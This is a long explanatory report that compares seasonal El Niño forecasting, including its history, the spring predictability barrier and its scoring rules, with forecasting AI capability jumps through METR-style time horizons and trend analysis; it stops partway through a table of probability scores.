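# What seasonal climate forecasting teaches about forecasting AI capability jumps

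## What El Niño forecasters and AI forecasters each try to predict

Seasonal climate forecasts predict average conditions over the coming months, not the weather on a particular day. The best-known ones predict the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), the irregular swing of the tropical Pacific between warm, neutral and cool states. Forecasters have issued monthly probabilities for those states for more than two decades and have checked how often they were right. AI forecasters do something similar but have a much shorter record. They pick a measure of what the leading AI models can do and estimate where it will stand months or years later.

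### El Niño, La Niña and the index

Surface winds along the equator in the Pacific normally blow from east to west. During El Niño they weaken, and sometimes reverse, while the surface of the central and eastern ocean warms. Rain that usually falls over Indonesia moves out over the open Pacific. La Niña is the opposite, with stronger easterly winds, cooler water and more rain over Indonesia. Michelle L'Heureux, in *What is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO) in a nutshell?*, traces the name El Niño to South American fishermen, who noticed that their coastal waters occasionally warmed around Christmas and named the warming after the Christ child. Gilbert Walker discovered a large-scale shift of air pressure across Indonesia and the tropical Pacific, but he didn't connect it to the ocean. Jacob Bjerknes and others realised in the late 1960s that the ocean warming and the pressure shift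 were parts of the same phenomenon.

According to the US National Weather Service's *What is El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO)?*, surface water becomes 1 to 3 °C warmer or cooler than normal about every three to seven years. Events tend to peak between November and February. They shift rainfall as far away as southern Africa and the southern United States, so farmers, water managers and aid agencies want warning of them.

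El Niño forecasters summarize the state of the ocean with one number, the Niño-3.4 index. It is the average sea surface temperature, in °C, of a fixed box in the east-central Pacific (5°N to 5°S, 120°W to 170°W) minus the long-term average for the same box and time of year. The official American index is averaged over three-month seasons that overlap (September–November, then October–December, and so on), so a year has twelve seasons, and each shares two months with the next. Since February 2026, the Climate Prediction Center, which issues the American outlook and is part of the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, has used a relative version of the index that subtracts the warming of the tropics as a whole.

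A value of +0.5 °C or more counts as El Niño and a value of −0.5 °C or less as La Niña, but a single reading is not enough. According to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026) briefing, El Niño "conditions" require a monthly departure of at least 0.5 °C, matching winds and rainfall, and a forecast that the departure will last three months. A full episode in the historical record requires at least five consecutive overlapping seasons past the threshold.

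The half-degree threshold is a convention, and other agencies use different ones. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses 0.8 °C. *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), describes how the two thresholds led to conflicting declarations in 2016/17. The Pacific cooled just enough to pass the American threshold but not the Australian one, so NOAA declared a La Niña and the Bureau at first did not, although the atmosphere and the regional effects fitted a moderate event. The disagreement affected early warning systems for East Africa, where a food crisis followed in 2017.

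### The monthly outlook

On the second Thursday of each month the Center publishes its outlook. A team of about ten people looks at the output of many models and at the latest observations, and settles on three probabilities (La Niña, neutral, El Niño) for each of nine overlapping seasons. The Climate Prediction Center's *Official NOAA CPC ENSO Probabilities* (2026) for October, which the team issued in the middle of a strong El Niño, looked like this:

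| Season | La Niña | Neutral | El Niño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep–Nov 2026 to Jan–Mar 2027 (five seasons) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Feb–Apr 2027 | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Mar–May 2027 | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Apr–Jun 2027 | 1% | 54% | 45% |
| May–Jul 2027 | 13% | 70% | 17% |

A zero here means a probability too small to show. The team was almost certain about the winter but much less certain about the following spring, when it thought neutral conditions were slightly more likely than a continuing El Niño.

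The lead time of a forecast is the time between issuing it and the period it covers. Forecasts with longer lead times are usually, but not always, less certain. On 14 May, with the weekly index at +0.4 °C and the ocean still neutral, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave El Niño an 82% chance for May–July and a 96% chance for December–February. Forecasters were more confident that El Niño was coming than that it would start immediately. Other bodies also publish probabilities for three-month periods. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) gave El Niño a nearly 100% chance for December–February, 90% for February–April and 80% for March–May.

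In this report, a forecast is a set of probabilities published before the outcome is known. "There will probably be an El Niño" is too vague to qualify, because readers can't tell how likely the forecaster thought it was.

A baseline is a simple forecast that a useful forecast must beat. For ENSO, the obvious baseline is how often each state has occurred in the same season in the past. *ENSO Forecast* (2020), from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, gives these frequencies for each season because they vary through the year.

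A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. No single result can establish this. When a reader complained about a forecast that had missed a La Niña, L'Heureux replied that an outcome with a 25% chance is supposed to happen a quarter of the time, and that judging such forecasts takes many events.

The ENSO Blog article *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?* describes the two kinds of models behind the outlook. Dynamical models start from current observations and use the equations of physics to compute how the ocean and atmosphere will change. They need a lot of computing, and forecasters often cannot tell which factor produced a particular result. Statistical models instead apply relationships from past data to current conditions. They need little computing, are easier to interpret,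 and serve as a benchmark for the dynamical models.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that forecasters use together, made by running one model many times or by running several models. Small differences in starting conditions can grow into large differences in the forecast, and each model has its own errors, so forecasters can judge the odds better from the spread of the set than from any single run.

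### The time horizon

AI has no direct measurement comparable to ocean temperature. Researchers start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with these scores. The tasks are often artificial, and designers often pick ones that current models fail. Scores also reach the top of the scale quickly, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025.

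A team at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposes the time horizon as an alternative. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The team measures it in four steps.

They first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from seconds to many hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours.

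Next, the researchers timed professionals doing the tasks. These people had about five years' experience on average, and they made more than 800 recorded attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers used their own estimates.

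Then the AI agents (models plus the software that gives them tools) tried every task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure.

Last, the researchers fitted a curve of success against task length for each agent:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted parameters. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 0.5, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which $p$ is 0.8, is $h\,e^{-1.39/\beta}$, because $\sigma(x) = 0.8$ at $x = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. For example, a hypothetical agent with $h$ = 100 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and succeeds on about one in five 500-minute tasks.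 Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

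On this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave a further update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

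In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the index by estimating the longest 50% horizon that any model would have reached by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She was therefore giving a 20% chance that the index would pass about 40 hours, which is the same kind of statement as a 17% chance of El Niño in May–July.

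### What counts as a capability jump

Because horizons keep growing, a new record is no surprise by itself. A capability jump is a rise in measured ability between successive leading models that is larger than the trend and measurement error would lead one to expect. Suppose the leading horizon goes from $h_1$ to $h_2$ in $m$ months, and a forecaster assumes a doubling time of $D$ months. The excess, in doublings, is

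$$\log_2\frac{h_2}{h_1} - \frac{m}{D}$$

and the rise is a jump if the excess is greater than the error the forecaster allows for.

In an invented series, three leading models come out seven months apart, with time horizons of 1, 2 and 8 hours. Is the step from 2 to 8 hours a jump?

| Assumed doubling time | Expected third horizon | Excess | Allowance for error | Jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 hours | 1 doubling | factor 1.5 (0.58 doublings) | yes |
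| 7 months | 4 hours | 1 doubling | factor 2.5 (1.32 doublings) | no |
| 4 months | 6.7 hours | 0.25 doublings | factor 1.5 (0.58 doublings) | no |

The score is 8 hours in every row.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on which trend the forecaster uses. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 207 days across all their models, but every 143 days across the 2024 models alone. Cotra estimated that the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. A jump can also change the estimated trend. When o3 came out above the long-run line (p = 0.006, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce), Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024. It is hard to tell from one model whether progress has taken a single large step or started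 on a steeper trend.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval overstates the difficulty of detecting jumps, because much of the error is common to all models and part of it cancels when one compares two models on the same tasks. For example, a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every horizon together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Forecasters should therefore judge a jump against the error in the ratio of two horizons, which should usually be smaller than the intervals around each. The cancellation probably helps least at the top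 of the range, where few tasks are left that could separate two strong models.

Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a model's time horizon can grow by a large multiple within the 2-to-30-minute range on a modest gain in ability.

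### Why set the two side by side

El Niño forecasters and AI forecasters each predict a single index, and their readers mostly care whether it will cross some threshold, even though Pacific water and language models have no mechanism in common.

Both fields have few independent events. Twenty years of monthly outlooks, each covering nine seasons, would make 2,160 seasonal forecasts, but ENSO swings come every three to seven years, so the forecasts would cover only about three to seven of them. Kwa and colleagues based their six-year trend on 12 leading AI models, all run on the same tasks. Both fields also combine several kinds of forecasting model with expert judgement. An AI trend line resembles a statistical ENSO model, and some AI forecasters try to model the causes of progress, as dynamical models do for the ocean. Cotra's adjustment from under 20 hours to 24 was a small version of the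 expert judgement the Center's team applies every month.

No published study appears to make this comparison at length, so the parallels and any conclusions about which practices carry over are this report's own.

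## Early El Niño forecasts and the spring predictability barrier, 1982 to 2001

### The missed El Niño of 1982–83

The El Niño of 1982–83 was the strongest in more than a century, but scientists noticed it only several months after it had begun. McPhaden, Busalacchi and colleagues (1998) explain in *The Tropical Ocean-Global Atmosphere observing system* that most ocean measurements reached researchers months or even years after they were taken, so scientists following the Pacific in 1982 had only scattered reports from islands and volunteer ships. Some reports gave very high surface temperatures, but scientists took them for errors because strong trade winds had not first raised sea level in the western Pacific, which they thought an El Niño required, and the warming had not begun off South America, as they thought it normally did.

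Faulty satellite data helped delay detection of the 1982 El Niño. The Mexican volcano El Chichón erupted in March and April, and within three weeks its aerosols had spread around the globe at low latitudes, making satellite readings of sea surface temperature several degrees too cold. The software at the US weather service treated these readings as cloud and replaced them with the long-term average, which produced a map of a nearly normal ocean. It then rejected the ship reports because they differed so much from the map. The El Niño was confirmed only in September and October, when the research ship Conrad found that the thermocline, the boundary between warm upper water and cold deep water, was 50 to 100 metres deeper than normal in the eastern Pacific. According to McPhaden (2026), the event was detected almost at its peak.

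Researchers were then planning an international programme on El Niño, the Tropical Ocean–Global Atmosphere programme (TOGA), and the failure made better ocean monitoring an obvious task for it. Engineers began work in 1983 on a cheap moored buoy that could measure temperature below the surface. By the end of 1994 an array of these buoys stretched across the equatorial Pacific and reported in real time, alongside satellites, drifting buoys, tide gauges and temperature probes that ships dropped along their routes.

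### The first dynamical forecasts

The first forecasts from a dynamical model came before most of those instruments were in place. In *Experimental forecasts of El Nino*, Cane, Zebiak and Dolan (1986) used a model of the tropical Pacific they had built for theoretical work. It was far simpler than the weather models of its day, and the only observations it used were wind reports from ships.

Cane and colleagues started from two feedback loops that Bjerknes had described. Normally the trade winds push warm surface water westward and draw cold water up in the east, and the resulting temperature contrast keeps the winds blowing. If the east warms, the winds weaken, less cold water rises, and the east warms further. Bjerknes couldn't explain why the Pacific switches from one loop to the other. Cane and colleagues proposed that the warm water along the equator acts as a reservoir. As an El Niño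 nears its peak, warm water flows toward the poles as well as eastward, and the reservoir empties. This leaves the east colder than normal, and another El Niño can't develop until enough warm water has flowed back. The refilling time varies from cycle to cycle, which would explain why El Niño comes at irregular intervals.

The reservoir also makes long lead times possible. Disturbances fade in about a month in the atmosphere and within a few months in the ocean's surface layer, so forecasts further ahead have to rely on something slower. The water below the surface changes more slowly because it holds far more heat. Cane and colleagues had too few subsurface measurements to use directly, so they estimated the reservoir's state by driving the ocean half of their model with the observed winds from January 1964 up to the start of each forecast. They then connected the ocean and atmosphere halves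 and let the model run with no further data.

The tests covered the run-up to the El Niños of 1972, 1976 and 1982, and to 1979, when none occurred. For each year, the model made six forecasts with starting dates three months apart, the first about two years ahead. It was right about whether an El Niño would occur in 19 of the 24 forecasts. Three of the five wrong forecasts were among the four that started in April.

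The 24 forecasts covered only four cases, though. On the most cautious count, Cane and colleagues had four independent forecasts, all correct, which coin flips would match one time in 16. They preferred to count eight, of which seven were correct, and coin flips would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

These were all hindcasts, but the paper also contained a real forecast. All six runs that started between August 1985 and January 1986 produced an El Niño in 1986. Before the paper went to press, the three added a note that no sign of one had appeared by the end of May and that no known event had begun later than June. The warming arrived in the second half of the year. In *On the Prediction of the El Nino of 1986-1987*, Barnett, Graham and colleagues judged that three classes of model had successfully predicted it three to nine months ahead, although the models got its size and timing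 only roughly right.

Cane and colleagues trusted the 1986 forecast partly because earlier sets of six one-year forecasts had never been wrong when they agreed. Kirtman, Shukla and colleagues (2001) tested this reasoning in *Current Status of ENSO Forecast Skill*, using hundreds of hindcasts from seven forecasting systems. They found little or no link between the agreement of forecasts started a month apart and their accuracy. One model's five forecasts from January to May 1975 agreed closely and were all badly wrong.

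### Why spring is difficult

The April failures are an early example of the spring predictability barrier, the drop in skill of ENSO forecasts that span the northern spring. *The Spring Predictability Barrier* (2015), an article on NOAA's ENSO Blog, measures skill as the share of the index's variance that forecasts explain (the squared correlation between forecast and outcome), averaged over 20 models for 2002–2011.

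| Latest data in the forecast | Season forecast | Variance explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | May–July | under 33% (dynamical models); almost none (statistical) | under 0.57; near 0 |
| May | November–January | nearly 50% | about 0.7 |
| July or August | November–January | about 75% | about 0.87 |
| October | November–January | nearly 90% | about 0.95 |

The April forecast for May–July and the October forecast for November–January have the same lead time. With only ten years of data, a value below about 45% could be due to chance.

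The usual explanation for the spring barrier is that El Niño events peak in winter and usually decay in spring. In October, forecasters mostly have to track an event that already exists, while in April they have to predict whether a new one will start, which is harder.

The index also varies little in spring and early summer, and this lowers the correlation even if forecasts are just as close in degrees. For a forecast with no bias in its level or amplitude,

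$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the forecast errors}}{\text{variance of the index}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C all year, while the index's standard deviation is 1.2 °C in winter and 0.5 °C in early summer. Forecasts then explain 1 − 0.16/1.44 = 89% of the variance in winter and 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 36% in early summer. So some of the barrier may come from how forecasters measure skill, and it would look smaller to a user who cares about errors in degrees.

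The ocean and atmosphere are also only loosely coupled in spring. The eastern Pacific is warmest then, so the contrast between east and west is small, and a change in sea temperature has less effect on the winds. The feedback that normally strengthens a developing event is therefore weak for a few months.

Chance matters more in spring, when the coupling between ocean and atmosphere is weak. Westerly wind bursts are spells of west wind over the equatorial Pacific that last days or weeks, and forecasters can't predict them months ahead. *How Predictable Is El Niño?* (Fedorov, Harper and colleagues, 2003) compares ENSO to a slightly damped pendulum kept moving by random blows. The effect of a burst depends on its timing. A burst during La Niña can weaken the next El Niño, while the same burst during a developing El Niño can speed it up and make it larger. When the coupling strengthens, around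 June, it amplifies the conditions left over from spring.

This account is plausible, but nobody has established it. *The Spring Predictability Barrier* points out that a weak signal and low predictability go together, so one doesn't explain the other. The contrast between east and west is greatest in autumn, yet ENSO peaks in winter, which fits poorly with the coupling argument. Cane and colleagues also explained their April failures differently. In their model, spring conditions let small errors in the starting state grow easily, which doesn't sound like weak coupling.

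### A limit of nature, or of models and data?

If the barrier comes from nature, better models and instruments won't remove it. The main evidence for a natural cause doesn't depend on models. The air-pressure index of the Southern Oscillation correlates least with its own future values in spring, as Gilbert Walker noticed in 1924. The seven systems that Kirtman and colleagues compared also had a similar seasonal pattern of skill, though they ranged from simple to complex.

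In 2017, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made its worst March ENSO forecast of 1993–2025. Models favoured El Niño, but La Niña followed. *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño* (Stockdale, 2026) reports that running today's systems on the 2017 data does not improve the result. The turn to La Niña may have been unpredictable, or today's models may share a fault. Stockdale says forecasters still don't fully understand it.

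Some forecasts lose much less skill in spring than others. Van Oldenborgh, Balmaseda and colleagues (2005), in *Did the ECMWF seasonal forecast model outperform statistical ENSO forecast models*, compared forecasts over 1987–2001. A simple statistical model in which the current anomaly fades over time had a negative correlation with observations when it forecast June from March. ECMWF's dynamical models, which use subsurface measurements, had a much smaller seasonal dip. Some statistical models that use subsurface data also lose less skill in spring than those that use only surface temperature. This suggests that the barrier in the simpler models came partly from missing information about conditions below the surface.

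Kirtman and colleagues included two versions of the Lamont model in their comparison, both successors to the one Cane, Zebiak and Dolan had used. The two versions differed only in how they set the starting conditions. At a six-month lead, the correlation was 0.59 for the older version and 0.74 for the newer one. The 99% intervals overlap, so the evidence of improvement is suggestive at best.

ECMWF's progress since then has been clearer. Balmaseda's *ENSO as meeting point for weather and climate* measures it by how far ahead the forecast correlation stays above 0.9, which rose from 2.8 months for the 1997 system to 4.5 months for the 2017 system. Without ocean observations, the 2017 system reached only 3.2 months. These figures cover the whole year, so they don't show how much of the gain came in spring.

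The barrier may also be less absolute than its name suggests. Kirtman and colleagues found that the correlation for a statistical model started in August or September fell below 0.5 the following spring and recovered in the summer, and the other systems did the same to a lesser degree. If spring destroyed the information in the starting state, forecasts shouldn't recover. The recovery fits better with a signal that is weak in spring and strengthens later. On the whole, the evidence suggests that better subsurface data and models have removed part of the barrier, and that wind bursts probably limit how much more can be removed, though nobody has measured that limit well.

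The achievable skill of El Niño forecasts also changes over decades. Lou, Newman and Hoell (2023), in *Multi-decadal variation of ENSO forecast skill since the late 1800s*, searched long climate simulations for moments that resembled the observed Pacific in a given month, and used what the simulation did next as the forecast. This method takes little computation and needs only surface temperature and sea level, so it works for periods with no subsurface measurements. Hindcasts for 1901–2010 from one modern coupled model had high skill at long lead times at both ends of the century and lower skill from the 1930s to the 1950s. Model improvements can't explain the change, because the model was the same throughout. Poor data can't easily explain it either, because skill was high at the start of the century, when observations were presumably at their worst.

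The cause is still unsettled. Lou (2023) attributes most of ENSO's variability to the climate system's internal behaviour, and expects forecast skill to rise if warming makes the swings larger. Whatever the cause, the first generation of forecasters worked in a favourable period, so skill scores from the 1980s and 1990s partly reflect the conditions of those decades.

### The 1997–98 El Niño and a simple baseline

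The very strong El Niño of 1997–98 was the first that many groups tried to forecast in real time. In June 1997 the US National Weather Service correctly warned of a severe winter on the west coast and in the southern states. *Science* ran a report headlined "Models win big in forecasting El Niño". In *NCEP Forecasts of the El Niño of 1997–98 and Its U.S. Impacts* (1999), Barnston, Leetmaa and colleagues at the Climate Prediction Center attributed the forecasts' success to better observations and monitoring as well as dynamical forecasting.

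Landsea and Knaff (2000), in *How Much Skill Was There*, disputed the claim about the models. Earlier studies had compared forecasts with persistence, the assumption that the current anomaly continues. Landsea and Knaff considered this far too easy to beat, since every El Niño ends. They used a tougher baseline, a statistical model called ENSO-CLIPER, short for climatology and persistence. They had designed it to make no claim to physical insight, as described in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (Knaff and Landsea, 1997).

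ENSO-CLIPER is a set of 480 regression equations, one for each combination of starting month, index and lead time. Each equation could use 14 candidate predictors, which were recent values or trends of four Pacific temperature indices and the Southern Oscillation index. Knaff and Landsea kept a predictor only if it was statistically significant and added at least 2.5% to the variance explained, and 72% of the equations had two predictors or fewer. They fitted the equations to data from 1950–94 and then left them unchanged. Roughly, the equations forecast that the Pacific will do what it has usually done after similar conditions.

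Landsea and Knaff collected real-time forecasts from 12 models for seven separate three-month seasons, from early 1997 to mid-1998. They called a forecast useful if its root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was below 1.0 °C for the Niño-3.4 index, and skilful if it beat ENSO-CLIPER. The errors for some of them, in °C, were:

| Forecast of Niño-3.4 | 0–2 months ahead | 3–5 months ahead | 6–8 months ahead |
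|---|---|---|---|
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| US weather service's dynamical model | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| Canonical correlation model (statistical) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Persistence | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.06 |

Every model in this table beat persistence easily, and none beat ENSO-CLIPER. When Landsea and Knaff scored the whole event, none of the 12 models beat ENSO-CLIPER at lead times up to eight months, though all but two always beat persistence. At lead times of 9 to 14 months, two statistical models beat ENSO-CLIPER by more than 5%, but their errors were too large to be useful. At 6 to 11 months, no model, including ENSO-CLIPER, predicted even half of the peak warming.

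The US weather service's dynamical model did best on the onset, with an error 31% below ENSO-CLIPER's at 6 to 8 months. Its forecast of the decay was poor, with an error of 1.43 °C against 0.41 °C. The *Science* report had relied on an analysis of the onset alone. Forecasters didn't need a good model for the winter outlook, because by June the warming was already under way and El Niño events tend to last into winter. In an American Meteorological Society debate, Robert Livezey argued for the models and Knaff against them, and the speakers were asked to keep the usefulness of the outlook separate from the skill of the models.

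"No skill" here means only that a model did not beat ENSO-CLIPER, which was itself a useful forecast up to about five months ahead. Landsea and Knaff acknowledged that ENSO-CLIPER contains some knowledge of how events develop. The gap between it and the US dynamical model was only 0.05 to 0.08 °C, over seven forecasts at each lead time. The test therefore shows that the models did not justify their extra cost in this event, but not that they were worse than ENSO-CLIPER.

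Kirtman and colleagues, among the modellers who replied, thought it unreasonable to judge overall skill from a single event. Their comparison used between 180 and 323 hindcasts from each of seven systems. Six months ahead, the correlations ran from 0.58 to 0.75, and the record was too short to say which system was best. A plain average of the systems reached 0.77. But they couldn't establish a difference in skill between the dynamical models and the statistical one, and they didn't include ENSO-CLIPER. Their objection weakens the evidence from 1997–98 but doesn't show that dynamical models had an advantage.

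Van Oldenborgh and colleagues did include ENSO-CLIPER. At a lead time of three months, its correlation for three-month averages of the Niño-3 index was 0.73, against 0.84 for ECMWF's second system. For Niño-3.4, a region further west, the figures were much closer, at 0.81 and 0.84. The dynamical models did better mainly in spring and early summer, when events start, and the statistical models were about as good by autumn and winter. Even with 15 years of forecasts, the difference from ENSO-CLIPER at this lead time wasn't statistically significant.

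Hindcasts covered most of those 15 years, and they can look better than real forecasts. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) shows one way this happens. Forecasters correct a model for its average error, and in hindcasts they often calculate that error from the same years they are testing. When Risbey and colleagues used only earlier years for the correction, dynamical models forecasting three months ahead did about as well as a simple linear regression, or slightly worse. Their test covered 1999–2016, so Landsea and Knaff's challenge still stood two decades later.

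Fedorov and colleagues accepted Landsea and Knaff's verdict on the forecasts but disagreed about what had gone wrong. They argued that an El Niño in 1997 was predictable but its strength was not, because the strength depended on several westerly wind bursts in quick succession. ECMWF's experience partly supports them. Its first system, which was not among the 12, predicted the 1997 event well in real time, though it underestimated the rapid growth in spring. Balmaseda puts that success down largely to beginner's luck. The second system underpredicted the same event because, she says, it could not generate wind bursts.

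Fedorov and colleagues argued that the real mistake was publishing a single curve, as most groups had done. They ran a simple model 200 times from the same starting state, with different random winds each time, and the range of outcomes widened until it was nearly flat after about 18 months. The model had no seasonal cycle, so the experiment tests the effect of wind noise in general, not the spring barrier. They concluded that forecasters should publish probabilities. That is sound advice, though it means that one El Niño isn't enough to judge how good the forecasters are.

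## How real-time El Niño forecasts have been scored since 2002

To settle disputes like the one over 1997–98, researchers need a long series of forecasts that nobody can revise afterwards. IRI began collecting one in February 2002.

### The archive

Every month, forecasting centres and research groups supply predictions of the Niño-3.4 index, and IRI plots them on one chart, called the plume because the lines spread apart with lead time. A model can cover up to nine overlapping seasons, starting with the one after the latest data. According to *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?*, the archive of these forecasts covers 28 models and is now the world's longest archive of real-time monthly ENSO forecasts. IRI (2026) published the February 2026 edition on the 19th.

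In a 2012 paper in the Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society, Anthony Barnston and four co-authors scored the archive's first nine years of forecasts as the groups had issued them. They note that IRI asked every group to measure departures from the 1971–2000 average, but some used other periods. Groups also replaced models with newer versions during those years.

A hindcast is an easier test than a real-time forecast, because the people who build the model already know what happened. Developers of dynamical models often tune them on the same years they later use to test them. Statistical modellers usually hold back a year, fit the model to the rest and forecast the missing year, but they may have picked their predictors after looking at the whole record, including the missing year. Real-time forecasters also face late data, computer failures and human error. Barnston's team wrote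 that such problems had affected the plume "more than once in a while".

Hindcasts have the advantage of covering more years. If a model's true correlation with the outcome is 0.8, a test on nine independent years will give a value between 0.40 and 0.94 in nine cases out of ten. With thirty years, the range narrows to 0.65–0.89. Researchers therefore have to choose between real-time forecasts, which are a realistic test but cover few events, and hindcasts, which cover more events but make the model look better than it is.

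### Scoring a single best guess

The most common score is the correlation between forecasts $f$ and observations $o$ over $n$ occasions:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)(o_t-\bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2\,\sum_t (o_t-\bar o)^2}}$$

Correlation measures how well a forecast matches the timing and relative size of the observed ups and downs. It ignores constant errors, so a model scores no worse for always running 1 °C too warm or for making every swing twice as large as it should be. Forecasters can often correct such errors afterwards, which is why many researchers treat correlation as the measure of a model's basic ability.

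The mean squared error skill score does penalise those faults. It compares the average squared error of the forecasts with that of a baseline that always predicts the long-term average:

$$\text{MSESS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0. Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic skill of ENSO predictions from the North American Multimodel Ensemble*, split the score into three parts:

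$$\text{MSESS} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{SD_f}{SD_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f - \bar o}{SD_o}\right)^2$$

Here $SD_f$ and $SD_o$ are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations. The score can't exceed the squared correlation. The second term penalizes swings of the wrong size, and the third penalizes forecasts that are too warm or too cold on average.

The penalty for swings of the wrong size is zero when the forecasts vary $r$ times as much as the observations. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gets its best score, 0.25, by predicting departures that are on average half the size of the real ones. If the forecasts vary as much as the observations, the score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If they vary 1.2 times as much, the score is −0.24, which is worse than predicting no departure at all.

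Barnston and colleagues found this fault in several of the eight North American models they tested. The models made overly strong predictions for the middle of the year, when skill was low, and some had negative skill scores even though their correlations were clearly above zero. In almost every case the predicted swings were too large. Averaging the models removed most of the problem because their exaggerations partly cancelled out.

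### Scoring probabilities

Neither score applies to a probability forecast like "60% El Niño". For those, ENSO researchers mostly use two other scores. Tippett, Ranganathan and colleagues (2017) describe both in *Assessing probabilistic predictions of ENSO phase and intensity from the North American Multimodel Ensemble*.

The ranked probability score puts the categories in order (La Niña, neutral, El Niño) and adds up the probabilities as it goes. With $C$ categories,

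$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{i=1}^{C-1}(P_i - O_i)^2, \qquad \text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{RPS}}}{\overline{\text{RPS}}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

$P_i$ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in category $i$ or below, and $O_i$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. A lower RPS is better. The bars stand for averages over many forecasts, and RPSS is the skill score.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and its skill score is the average gain over the baseline:

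$$\text{LSS} = \overline{\ln p} - \overline{\ln q}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the forecast and the baseline gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose a forecast gives 10% to La Niña, 30% to neutral and 60% to El Niño, the baseline gives one third to each, and El Niño occurs. The forecast's running totals are 0.1 and 0.4, and both $O$ values are 0, so its RPS is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The baseline's running totals are 1/3 and 2/3, so its RPS is 0.556. The skill is 1 − 0.17/0.556 = 0.69, and the log gain is ln(0.6/0.333) = 0.59.

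The table adds a bolder forecaster, who gives 2%, 8% and 90%.

| Forecast (La Niña / neutral / El Niño) | Outcome | RPS | Baseline RPS | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 30 / 60 | El Niño | 0.17 | 0.556 | +0.59 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | Neutral | 0.37 | 0.222 | −0.11 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | La Niña | 1.17 | 0.556 | −1.20 |
| 2 / 8 / 90 | El Niño | 0.01 | 0.556 | +0.99 |
| 2 / 8 / 90 | Neutral | 0.81 | 0.222 | −1.43 |
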